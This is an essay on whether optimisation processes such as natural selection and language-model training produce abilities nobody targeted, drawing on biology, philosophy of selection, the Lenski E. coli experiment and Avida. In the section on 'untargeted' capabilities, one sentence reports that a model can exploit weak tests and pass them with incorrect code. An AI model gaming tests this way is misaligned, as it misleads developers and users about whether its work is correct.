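# Can optimisation produce abilities that nobody aimed for? Evolution, machine training and bootstrapping

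## What does it mean for an ability to be unintended?

Natural selection favours organisms that leave more descendants. Over roughly four billion years, it has produced a species some of whose members prove theorems. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly to predict the next piece of a text, and the trained models can write working software. Neither reproductive success nor accuracy at predicting text is defined in terms of these abilities, and people often call such abilities unintended. The word covers several claims, which need to be separated before anyone can ask where the abilities came from, because a claim that holds for theorem-proving may fail for programming.

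The evolutionary case appeals to AI researchers because it certainly happened. In *AI-GAs*, a proposal for algorithms that would themselves produce general AI, the computer scientist Jeff Clune (2019) described Darwinian evolution as a "remarkably unintelligent algorithm" that began with the simplest replicators and ended with the human mind. He took this as an existence proof, while granting that evolution needed an unfathomable amount of computation. (Clune writes that evolution "bootstrapped itself up", but in arguments about AI the word usually has the narrower meaning of a system using its present abilities to improve itself or the process that makes its successors.) Evolution shows that a process with no understanding of mathematics can produce mathematicians, but this leaves open whether mathematical ability helped anyone to leave descendants or merely came along with something that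 did.

The software case is less clear. The rule for predicting text does not mention programming, but developers include a lot of code in the training text, and many add a later stage of training that rewards working code. Whether programming was "unintended" therefore depends on which stage of training is considered, as well as on what the word means.

### Variation, score and retention

An optimisation process repeatedly changes a system and keeps the changes that score better on some measure, called the objective. Each round builds on the changes kept from earlier rounds.

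The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated these conditions for natural selection in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out his version along with criticisms of it. Individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these differences. In Darwin's example, wolves vary in leg length, longer-legged wolves run faster and catch more prey, and their cubs inherit the longer legs. Philosophers have found cases that Lewontin's wording does not cover. For example, if two variants leave the same number of offspring but one breeds twice as fast, the faster one will spread. The conditions still hold roughly if "score" includes the speed of reproduction as well as the number of young.

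Fitness is a biologist's summary of who left descendants, and natural selection happens without anyone computing it. In machine training, by contrast, developers write the objective as a formula, and a computer evaluates it at every step.

A neural network is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for each input. Gradient descent, the standard way to train one, calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the error, then moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it. Each step starts from the parameters the last one produced, so the process keeps what it has gained. Variation is harder to locate here than among wolves, because gradient descent uses calculus to find a good small change directly, without building rival networks or trying the possible changes one by one. The comparison with evolution therefore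 holds for the cycle of "change, score, keep", but anything that depends on populations, such as chance differences in which individuals breed, does not automatically carry over.

For a language model the error is the cross-entropy loss, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the piece of text at position t, the bar means "given everything before it", and the sum runs over all N positions. Suppose a text reads "She poured the tea into the" and the next word is "cup". If a model gives "cup" a probability of 0.5, its loss on that word is −ln 0.5, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the probability is 0.25, the loss is 1.39. Each halving of the probability adds another 0.69, so the loss is 4.61 at a probability of 0.01 and zero at a probability of 1. A lower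 loss is better, and the formula depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the actual text.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of web pages, books, articles and program code, which software has split into tokens (words or fragments of words). For each prediction, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, the loss compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, and gradient descent adjusts the parameters. The text itself supplies the answers, so no human has to mark the predictions. The loss formula is the same whether the passage is a recipe, a proof or a sorting routine.

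Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes later and works from a different score. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which presents a training recipe for open language models. Developers had commonly scored a model's answers with a reward model, a second network that estimates how good an answer is. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a function that checks whether the answer is correct. The method suits any field in which a machine can do the checking, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics (through symbolic algebra or proof software), code (through test suites), formal logic, factual questions and games. As *DéjàQ* (2026) formulates it, training maximises the expected value of

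r(x, y) − β D(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the problem, y is an answer that the model produces, and r is 1 if the check accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. The other term penalises the model π for drifting away from a reference model π_ref; D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

Variation arises here because the model generates several answers to the same problem. Say it produces eight and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, so in the simplest scheme each correct answer scores 0.75 above average and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the correct answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable. The check applies only to the result. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that every token in an answer receives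 the same reward, whether it is part of a decisive step or an idle remark.

### Selection of and selection for

If an idle remark can share in the reward, then the fact that a process strengthened a trait does not show that the trait helped earn the reward. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober introduced a pair of terms for this distinction in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection*. As Sober (2008) restated them in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, there is selection *of* a trait when individuals that have it are fitter on average than individuals that lack it, whether or not the trait is the reason. There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better.

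Sober illustrated the point with a child's toy, which Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, describes as a stack of four platforms whose holes get smaller from top to bottom. Someone puts in balls of various sizes and colours and shakes the toy. Only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. The shaking has selected balls that are both small and green, but it has selected them only for being small. Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, explains that the test is to imagine the two properties separated. A large green ball would not have reached the bottom, but a small ball of another colour would have.

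Real organisms have many such pairs of traits. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, so in a population where only some animals have hearts, the same animals do both. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, uses the heart to answer Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who had argued in *What Darwin Got Wrong* that a mindless process cannot distinguish between two traits that always occur together. Sober replies that the two traits differ causally whether or not anything notices. An animal would survive if its heart were muffled but die if its heart stopped pumping. Geneticists run a similar test when they disable one of two genes that always travel together and see which loss harms the organism. Although the test is designed by people, it reveals a fact about a mindless process. Sober had also noticed that Fodor accepted the verdict about the toy because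 its mechanism settles the matter, and he asked why mechanisms in nature should not settle it just as well. His argument seems right, and it applies more strongly to machine training, where the scoring mechanism is a few lines of code that anyone with access can read.

*Does teleology hang on in Venice* (2010), a post on the philosophy blog Evolving Thoughts, raises a more practical doubt. It argues that the distinction doesn't exist independently of an observer, since every physical difference makes some causal difference, and that researchers almost never have enough information to say which trait was selected for. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the example of the muffled heart, and the post itself allows that some features matter more than others. The warning about evidence still holds, because it is easy to see that a trait has spread but much harder to show that the trait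 caused its own spread. Claims about what evolution or training "really" selected for are often made without the experiment that would show this.

Luque objects that the toy is only a filter, whereas selection can work without removing anyone. He imagines ten birds on an island with unlimited food, one pair of which digests twice as fast. No bird dies early or fails to breed, yet the quick digesters' genes spread. In his own model, each blue ball adds two copies of itself per generation and each red ball adds one. Starting from one of each, there are 243 blue and 32 red after five generations, so blue makes up 88 per cent of the population though no ball has been eliminated. Sober's distinction still applies, because the selection is for colour, which sets the rate of copying. Copying also allows further rounds of selection. Shaking the toy can never produce a ball smaller than the smallest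 one that went in, but a process that copies its successes and varies the copies can produce things that were not there at the start, as when a light-sensitive patch becomes an eye over many rounds. Gradient descent can do the same by adjusting a network a million times.

### Four things that "unintended" can mean

In the weakest sense, an ability is unintended if it raises the score but isn't specified in the objective. Nearly every useful ability is unintended in this sense. The definition of reproductive success doesn't include legs or theorems, and the cross-entropy formula has no term for spelling. A model that learns subject-verb agreement will give "are" a higher probability after "the dogs", which will lower its loss. In Sober's terms, there was selection for this skill, even though nobody wrote it into the score.

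Evolution can select for a particular trait even if it selects only for reproduction, and training can select for a particular skill even if it selects only for prediction. The philosophers Goode and Griffiths argued the point about evolution in 1995, and Artiga examines their argument. Selection favoured the polar bear's thick coat for its warmth, and the coat's weight came with it. Suppose we apply Sober's test to warmth and "enhancing fitness". A warm coat that did nothing for fitness would not have spread, while a coat that enhanced fitness without being warm would have. By that reasoning selection was never for warmth, which is absurd because warmth is how the coat enhanced fitness. Goode and Griffiths conclude that the two descriptions belong to different levels and do not compete. Artiga rejects their account of levels because a coat can be warm without enhancing fitness, whereas a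 ball cannot be red without being coloured. On either view the conclusion about warmth is still absurd, and it is the same mistake to call a model's skill incidental because the model "was only trained to predict text" when that skill is one of the ways it predicts text.

A by-product, by contrast, exists because it is linked to something that was selected, though it did not itself raise the score. The thump of the heart and the weight of the coat are by-products. Training can produce them too. Suppose a model tends to write "let us check the units" in its correct solutions. If the phrase appears equally often in its wrong solutions, the updates that make it more likely and those that make it less likely will roughly cancel over many samples. But if the phrase happens to accompany a sound method, it will become more common along with the method, even if the model never checks any units.

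A trait may also arise for one function, or for none, and later serve another. Biologists call this exaptation. For example, a company can build a customer service assistant on a pretrained model's ability to continue the transcript of a conversation, even though the model did not acquire that ability by answering customers' questions. Identifying an exaptation requires knowing a trait's history as well as its present use, because a trait that is clearly useful today may have spread for some other reason.

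Finally, people call an ability unintended when its designers failed to foresee it. This describes the designers' expectations, not how the ability arose. An ability can surprise them even if it lowered the loss throughout training, and they can predict a by-product. Much of the discussion of surprise is about "emergent" abilities, which are near chance level in smaller models and well above it in larger ones. Natural selection has no intentions and foresees nothing, so this meaning doesn't apply to it, and saying that evolution "did not intend" mathematics is trivially true. A substantive claim about evolution would be that mathematical ability raised fitness, that it was a by-product of something else that did, or that it put older abilities to a new use.

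For trained systems, *untargeted* is a more useful term than "unintended". A capability is untargeted if the objective does not name it and nobody deliberately included a task for it. Unlike a developer's state of mind, this can be checked, at least in principle, against a record of the training. By this definition, programming is a weaker example than the opening puzzle suggests. It was a target if developers added code to the pretraining text because they wanted a model that can program, or if they rewarded the model for passing tests. Even then, what the score measures may differ from what the developers wanted. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that a model can exploit weak tests and pass them with incorrect code, in which case training selected for passing the tests rather than for programming correctly.

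This discussion concerns capabilities, meaning what a system can do when someone sets it to do it. Goals, the things it aims at or tends to bring about, are separate. A strong chess player who deliberately loses a game still has the ability to win it, and a language model may be able to write a program that steals passwords even if it declines every request for one. Arguments about goals also use the comparison with evolution, usually by pointing out that selection rewarded reproduction, yet many people use contraception to avoid it. That example concerns what people want, whereas the puzzle about theorems and software concerns what people and models can do, whether or not they want to do it.

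## Has natural selection produced abilities it did not select for?

Natural selection has produced traits that it did not select for, such as the redness of blood. It is harder to say whether it has also produced whole abilities that it did not select for. Biologists and psychologists have argued about this since the 1970s. They often return to the human intellect, because it includes abilities, such as proving theorems, that hardly anyone thinks helped Stone Age people have more children.

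### Spandrels and feathers

The modern argument starts from the ceiling of St Mark's in Venice, where a dome rests on rounded arches. Wherever two arches meet at right angles, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. An architect who sets a dome on four such arches gets four spandrels whether he wants them or not. Mosaicists filled each one with an evangelist and, below him, a man pouring water from a pitcher. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might think the triangles exist to hold them. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, accused their fellow evolutionists of making this mistake about organisms. (Stephen Jay Gould was a palaeontologist; Richard Lewontin had stated the conditions for natural selection nine years before.)

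Finding a use for a trait doesn't show that the trait exists because of that use. A label at Boston's Museum of Science suggested that *Tyrannosaurus* may have used its tiny front legs to help itself up from a lying position. Gould and Lewontin didn't doubt that the animal used them for something. But its ancestors had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of the head and hind legs growing larger. If so, we can explain why they shrank without assuming that shorter front legs were an advantage.

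Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists seldom tested their stories. David Barash placed a stuffed male near two mountain bluebird nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs appeared and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive towards both the model and their own mates the first time, and much less so later. Barash concluded that males guard against infidelity while it can still reduce the number of offspring they father. But the birds may just have learned that the model was a dummy. Barash could have tested this by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers repeated the work with eastern bluebirds, they saw no aggression towards mates at any stage, and proposed an adaptive explanation for that too.

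By-products often arise because the parts of a body grow together. Gould and Lewontin cite breeding experiments with mice in which selecting only for body size also changed the brain. Brain mass rose roughly as body mass to the power 0.35, so a mouse with twice the body mass would have a brain about 27 per cent heavier.

A by-product may later turn out to be useful. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, pointed out that biologists had no name for a useful trait that selection had not built for its present use, and coined "exaptation" for it. They proposed to keep "adaptation" for traits that selection built for their current role. Their example of a trait with no original use came from Darwin. The bones of a baby mammal's skull have not yet fused, which helps the head through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles, which only have to get out of a broken egg, have the same open joints.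 Darwin inferred that the joints came from the way skulls grow and that mammals later benefited from them.

Feathers illustrate the other route, in which a trait that evolved for one use acquires another. In the scenario that Gould and Vrba borrowed from other palaeontologists, feathers first kept a small dinosaur warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped its descendants catch insects, and those arms later became wings. The African black heron now also uses its wings to fish, standing in shallow water and spreading them into a canopy whose shade lets it see the fish.

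Gould and Vrba did not claim that this history was correct, but they said that a feathered, running dinosaur ancestral to birds would show that early feathers were not adaptations for flight. The earliest feathers did belong to dinosaurs that could not fly, according to Live Science's *Exaptation*. That rules out flight as the original function, but it doesn't show that feathers first served for warmth.

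### What selection does with a borrowed trait

The feathers that kept dinosaurs warm were not enough for flight. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) lists what else was needed: more aerodynamic feathers, muscles strong enough to flap, eyesight suited to moving through the air, and perhaps feet that could land without injury. Selection had to produce all of these. Even a trait that needs no change for its new use decays without selection, because harmful mutations accumulate.

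Gould accepted much of this adaptationist reply. He and Vrba had written that a co-opted structure will probably not be perfect for its new role and will develop "secondary adaptations". Gould also agreed that natural selection is the only known cause of complex, workable design. A by-product can therefore explain how an ability began, but seldom how it reached its finished form.

Some critics conclude that the word "exaptation" is unnecessary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1995 that if you go back far enough, every adaptation developed from a structure that had some other use or none. Why Evolution Is True's *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* makes a similar argument about penguin wings, which are modified for swimming and which it regards as simply adaptations with a history. Buss and colleagues think Dennett is partly right but goes too far. The history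 of feathers helps to explain why they have heat-retaining features that contribute nothing to flight. Keeping the word seems reasonable, especially for abilities so recent that selection has had little time to modify them.

Anyone who calls an ability a by-product has to say what it is a by-product of. This is easy for the belly button, which is the scar left by the umbilical cord that fed the fetus. According to *Consciousness at sea* (2025), a by-product explanation may be harder to establish than an adaptive one, because it needs both an adaptive account of the main trait and a developmental account of how the two traits are linked. "Humans have big brains, so they can do mathematics" doesn't explain why big brains were selected for or how their development leads to mathematical ability.

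Gould's own claims about the mind were open to this objection. In 1991 he described the by-products of the large human brain as a mountain beside an adaptive molehill, and his examples included religion, reading, writing, the fine arts and war. Buss and colleagues replied that he had treated two different processes as one. Natural selection co-opted feathers for flight by favouring the animals that flew better. Reading and writing are too recent for selection to have produced them in this way, so people must have put their existing minds to these new uses themselves. Buss and colleagues also listed thirty recent findings about humans that came from thinking about adaptation, but found none that came from thinking about exaptation. This is a fair criticism of exaptation as a research programme, but it doesn't show how common exaptations are.

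The distinction between the two kinds of co-opting matters a great deal for mathematics. Calculus is highly refined, yet it is only about 350 years old. If selection on genes did not refine it, something else must have.

### Wallace's problem

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that it could not have produced the human intellect. He first published this view in an 1869 review of Charles Lyell's books on geology, and argued it at length in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870). He reasoned that selection can only produce traits that are useful to their owner at the time. The people he called "savages", who had no advanced mathematics or philosophy, had brains nearly as large as those of European scholars and, he believed, much the same latent capacities. But he thought their way of life required very little of this,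 so selection could have given them only "a brain a little superior to that of an ape". Since they had far more, Wallace concluded that some higher intelligence had guided human development.

Darwin wrote to Wallace that he differed "grievously". In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he argued that people in the simplest societies had used observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason to invent weapons, tools, traps, boats and ways of making fire, so selection could have favoured these abilities. Gould and Vrba also credit Darwin with arguing that a brain built by selection for one complex set of functions can, because of its intricate structure, do countless other things unrelated to its origin.

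Wallace was right that selection has no foresight and cannot prepare a brain to learn geometry in the future. But he badly underestimated how much thinking a forager's life requires, and he wrongly assumed that an ability can evolve only if it was itself useful. Human hands can play the piano because the same fingers were useful for other things, even though the ability to play gave our ancestors no advantage.

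The second answer needs more than an appeal to complicated brains, since many animals have them but only humans do algebra. A satisfactory account has to identify which older abilities mathematics draws on and explain why humans have them.

The question is hard to answer partly because nobody has established why the human brain tripled in size between the australopiths and modern humans. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) explains why the usual evidence is weak. Researchers look for something that correlates with brain size, such as diet or the size of social groups, and treat it as the cause. But if animals with bigger brains live in larger groups, the brains may have grown for some other reason and made large groups possible afterwards. Human brain expansion also happened only once, and nobody can repeat it.

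González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore use a mathematical model and compare its predictions with measurements of six hominin species. In the model, a female divides her energy between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Some of the brain's energy goes into learning and retaining skills, which she uses to get more energy, for instance by foraging or cooperating with others. Her chance of survival is the same at every age, and her fertility depends on how many egg follicles are ready for ovulation. Selection thus acts directly only on the follicles. The model still reproduces many features of how hominin brains and bodies grew and evolved, so the two researchers describe brain size as a spandrel, or by-product, of selection on fertility.

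"By-product" here means only that brain size has no direct effect on fitness in the model's equations. A better brain brings in energy that follicles need, so in Sober's terms there would arguably be selection *for* the brain after all, acting through that energy. The result also depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that females reproduce by cloning. It concerns the size of the brain and does not explain why a large brain should be able to follow a proof.

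### Older abilities, recycled circuits and inherited knowledge

In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) addresses Wallace's problem. Plants and animals defend themselves with poisons, spines, speed and camouflage, which take generations to evolve. Humans can overcome these defences within a lifetime by working out how things behave. They build traps, drive game together and remove toxins from plants. Pinker argues that this way of life favoured intuitive ideas about objects, forces, places and other people's beliefs. He argues that it also favoured language, because a person can give knowledge to a relative or trade it with a neighbour without losing it.

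Pinker's first hypothesis addresses Wallace's claim that early humans had little use for intelligence. To explain how minds that evolved to solve problems like making traps can also prove theorems, he adds a second hypothesis: people can apply older ideas, such as motion and force, to abstract subjects by metaphor, and combine them. Such metaphors are common in everyday speech. A meeting can be *moved* from Monday to Tuesday, and an argument can be *forceful*. Mathematicians do something similar when they treat numbers as points on a line.

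The first half of Pinker's account is better supported than the second. Traps and detoxified food help people to survive, and foragers all over the world rely on them. The evidence from metaphor is more indirect, because people may talk about time in spatial words without using the same mental machinery to think about time and space. Pinker suggests looking for traces of selection in genes that affect cognition. Such traces could show that selection favoured certain variants, but not easily whether the benefit came from toolmaking, gossip or something else. *More Thumbs Than Rules* (2022) raises the general concern about human reasoning, arguing that the usefulness of a mental shortcut doesn't explain its origin and that rationality may itself be an exaptation.

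Reading provides a cleaner test because we know roughly when it began. Writing is a little over five thousand years old, and most people could not read until the last few centuries, so selection has had too little time and opportunity to build a brain region for reading. Yet reading activates much the same small patch of the left hemisphere, towards the back and underside of the brain, in people who use very different scripts. Arithmetic also usually activates the same areas of the parietal lobes. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen (2007), in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps*, call this a paradox. They propose that cultural inventions take over circuits that evolved for an older function similar enough to be converted, a process they call neuronal recycling. For reading, the older function is recognising objects by sight, and for arithmetic it is a rough sense of quantity that humans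 share with other animals.

If reading takes over part of an existing circuit, then learning to read should change that circuit and may make it worse at its earlier job. Dehaene and other colleagues looked for both effects in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (2010). They scanned the brains of 31 adults who had learned to read as children, 22 who had learned as adults and 10 who could not read. In more literate people, the reading patch responded more strongly to writing and slightly less strongly to faces. Most of the changes appeared even in people who had learned as adults, so they came from learning rather than from a process confined to childhood.

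This is good evidence that a brain can acquire a specialised skill that selection never favoured. The conversion happens anew in each reader, within a single lifetime. Dehaene also argues that the inventors and users of scripts gradually settled on shapes that the visual system handles well, so part of the fit comes from changes to the writing. Recycling explains less about advanced mathematics. It can explain why a child's sense of quantity is a foundation for arithmetic, but a proof about infinite sets requires much more than a sense of quantity.

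Culture accounts for part of that distance. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their achievements less to individual intelligence than to cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that people learn from others, improve and pass on, until no one could have worked it out alone. One of his cases is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. The explorers saw local Aboriginal people living on a fern called nardoo and began to eat it too. They did not know all the steps that make it safe, and they grew weaker even when they had plenty of it. Burke and Wills died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha people took him in.

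Henrich also draws on experiments in which chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children took the same tests. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better than either ape at learning a solution by watching somebody else. On this evidence, young humans do not start with much better all-round reasoning than other apes, but they are much better at learning what other people know.

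Cumulative culture supplies what was missing from the adaptationist reply. Selection on genes could not have refined calculus in three and a half centuries, but teachers, students and rivals could, by keeping the notations and methods that worked. Cumulative culture also helps explain why people with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years without algebra, which would be odd if everyone were born with the ability. But people also need brains that can learn what culture passes on. Chimpanzees raised in human homes do not learn algebra, however patiently they are taught. Henrich thinks culture and genes changed together, with accumulated know-how giving an advantage to people who were better at learning it.

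The three accounts are more compatible than their different emphases suggest. Selection probably favoured reasoning about objects, quantities and people, along with a strong tendency to learn from others. People who learn advanced mathematics put those abilities to a new use, each converting existing brain circuits and drawing on methods that others have already worked out. How much each part contributes is unknown. Researchers separately dispute whether this shows that the brain is a general-purpose learner.

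### How much can one success tell us about the odds?

However these questions are settled, evolution shows that optimising for an objective that doesn't include mathematics can produce mathematicians. It is much harder to say whether this outcome was likely or a fluke.

A species can easily fail to evolve an ability that would have helped it, because chance eliminates most new mutations, even useful ones, while they are still rare. Gould and Lewontin note that a new mutation that gives its carriers a reproductive advantage *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of becoming established. With an advantage of 1 per cent, about 98 of every 100 such mutations disappear.

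Humans are also poorly placed to judge from their own case how likely intelligence is to evolve. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) explain why in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, which examines the argument that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because blind evolution produced human intelligence. Only intelligent beings can ask how hard intelligence is to evolve, and they will always find that it evolved on their own planet.

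Suppose that intelligence is either easy, and evolves on every Earth-like planet, or hard, and evolves on one in a billion. Let E be the observation that it evolved here. Bayes' rule gives

P(easy | E) / P(hard | E) = [P(E | easy) / P(E | hard)] × [P(easy) / P(hard)]

If the universe has enough planets, intelligent observers exist somewhere under both hypotheses, and all of them observe E. Both probabilities in the left square bracket are then 1, so observing E does not change the odds.

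Not everyone accepts that calculation. Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption, your existence favours hypotheses that predict more observers. The easy hypothesis predicts a billion times as many inhabited planets, so your existence strongly favours it and the objection disappears. Critics reply that the same reasoning would let a philosopher become almost certain that the universe is enormous without any astronomical evidence. Shulman and Bostrom do not claim to settle the dispute, but conclude that the objection loses all or some of its force depending on which principle is right.

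Their more concrete response uses convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar traits. Observers will always find that intelligence evolved in their own lineage, but they need not find it in crows or octopuses. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived more than 500 million years ago and had, at most, a simple nervous system. Yet octopuses solve problems and learn from experience, and some crows make tools. If getting from simple nervous systems to flexible problem-solving took extraordinary luck, it would be surprising for several lineages to have come so far.

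The evidence covers only some of the steps that led to human abilities, though. Humans, crows and octopuses share the origin of life, complex cells and the first neurons, and any of these could have been very improbable. Earth may also be an unusually favourable planet. The evidence also stops short of mathematics, which no crow or octopus does. If Henrich is right that cumulative culture made the difference, the decisive step may be one that only the human lineage has taken very far, and we can learn almost nothing from convergence about how likely it was. Nobody can rerun the history of life to find out, but biologists can repeat much smaller pieces of evolution in flasks and on computers.

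## What do controlled experiments with evolution show?

In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain, each in its own flask. Every day, researchers move one hundredth of each culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply until the food runs out. Growing back a hundredfold takes about 6.6 doublings, so each population goes through more than 2,000 generations a year. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of each population. They can compare how the twelve populations have evolved from the same start, and they can thaw a sample to rerun a population's evolution from that point.

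### One flask in twelve

The bacteria live on glucose, but the liquid also contains about twelve molecules of citrate for each molecule of glucose, added to bind metals rather than as food. *E. coli* cannot normally grow on citrate when oxygen is present, which helps microbiologists identify the species. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) described an exception in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*. In one population, cells that could grow weakly on citrate had appeared by about generation 31,500. Their descendants took over after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold.

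*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) reports that no other population has evolved the ability to grow on citrate, even after another twenty years. Yet the populations are very similar in fitness, the usual measure of success. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* puts the typical gain over 50,000 generations at about 70 per cent, with populations differing by only a few per cent. Separate runs can thus reach nearly the same fitness and still produce organisms with different abilities.

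The ability to use citrate may have come from a very rare mutation that occurred by chance in one flask, or earlier mutations in that flask may have made it easier to evolve. To find out which, Lenski's group restarted evolution from 270 clones, each grown from a single cell, taken from different points in the population's history. The replays produced 17 new citrate-using mutants from 13 of the clones. All 13 clones dated from generation 20,000 or later, which showed that something in the population's history had made the ability easier to evolve.

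Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) worked out the genetics in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is switched off when oxygen is present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters. This put one copy of the gene next to a promoter, a kind of genetic switch, that works in oxygen, so an old gene acquired a new use, as in exaptation.

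When the researchers built the same arrangement into a late clone that couldn't use citrate, the clone began to use it, but only weakly. After the glucose ran out, the cells took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, though the daily routine allows only 24 hours between transfers. Even so, they had a 1 per cent advantage over their parent strain. Extra copies of the arrangement made growth on citrate much stronger, but only in cells with the right history. When the researchers put the same high-copy version into the original ancestor and into clones from three later lineages, it worked well only in the clone from the lineage that had produced the citrate users.

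The preparation seems to have had little to do with citrate. *E. coli* growing on glucose excretes acetate, which other cells can eat. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* reports that adapting to this acetate appears to have changed the cells' metabolism so that access to citrate, previously harmful, became slightly helpful. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* links part of the change to a mutation that improved growth on acetate. If this is right, readiness for citrate was a by-product of selection for using acetate. Citrate use itself was not a by-product, because it raised fitness almost as soon as it appeared. But nobody was aiming for it, since citrate had not been added to the flasks to see whether the bacteria would eat it.

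Other microbiologists doubt that the ability is as hard to evolve as the long wait suggests. Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, grew the bacteria with citrate as the only food, or with a little glucose or glycerol added. They waited a week between transfers of the supplemented cultures, which gave slow-starting citrate users time to benefit. They obtained 46 independent mutants, some within as few as 12 generations. Bacteria without the transporter gene never evolved the ability. Lenski's own strain evolved it in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks.

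Van Hofwegen and colleagues conclude that the rarity was an artefact of Lenski's routine, which diluted weak citrate users away before they could benefit from citrate. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, likewise ask whether intermittent selection caused the delay, rather than an accident of history. But the replays compared early and late clones from the same population, and only late ones succeeded, so history mattered under Lenski's conditions. The quick experiments show that it matters much less when citrate is the main food available. They do not show the whole route for Lenski's strain, because the mutants they produced from it still grew poorly and the researchers stopped before those mutants improved.

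Citrate use took fifteen years to evolve in one experiment and a few weeks in the other. The experiments differed mainly in how strongly their conditions favoured it, so a long wait is poor evidence that an ability is intrinsically hard to evolve.

### Paying for the intermediate steps

Citrate use was a short step from what *E. coli* could already do. An ability that needs dozens of parts to work together poses a harder problem. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied it in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), using organisms that consist entirely of computer code.

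The organisms live in a program called Avida. Each one is a list of instructions that copies itself, with occasional random errors, into a neighbouring place on a grid, where the copy replaces whatever was there. An organism needs processing time to run its instructions, and it gets more if it performs certain logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The most difficult operation, called EQU, compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they match and a 0 wherever they differ. The organisms' only logical instruction is NAND, which outputs a 0 if both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. Building EQU takes at least five NANDs. The reward doubles with each additional NAND an operation requires, so the two simplest operations multiply an organism's processing time by 2 and EQU multiplies it by 32.

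Every population began with 3,600 copies of an organism that could reproduce but not perform any of these functions. The researchers then varied what they rewarded.

| Functions rewarded | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler functions | 23 of 50 |
| EQU and six or seven simpler functions | 124 of 360 |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations rewarded only for EQU tried about 21.5 million different programs on average, against 12.2 million where every function earned a reward, so they did not fail for lack of attempts. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible programs of the ancestor's length, and blind search covers almost none of them. Zero successes in fifty runs is compatible with a true success rate of a few per cent, and longer runs might have produced a success, but the gap between 0 and 23 successes is far too large to be due to chance.

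In the lineage that the researchers traced most closely, EQU appeared with a single mutation. The program had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 stopped EQU from working. Of those 35, 22 also contributed to simpler functions that the program could perform. Selection had kept these instructions because the simpler functions were already rewarded, and the last mutation combined them to perform EQU.

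EQU evolved at least once under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two simpler functions, so no particular one was essential. Not every step had to be beneficial, either. Just before EQU appeared, a mutation had knocked out NAND and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared. A lineage can survive an occasional harmful mutation, but it cannot evolve EQU without any rewards along the way.

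The researchers chose a function that can be built from simpler useful ones, and one might object that this rigged the result. Lenski and colleagues answer that evolutionary theory requires such simpler functions, which seems fair. The choice still limits what anyone can infer about other abilities, because somebody has to show that those abilities also have useful intermediate steps. For human mathematics, such steps might include keeping track of quantities or planning a trap.

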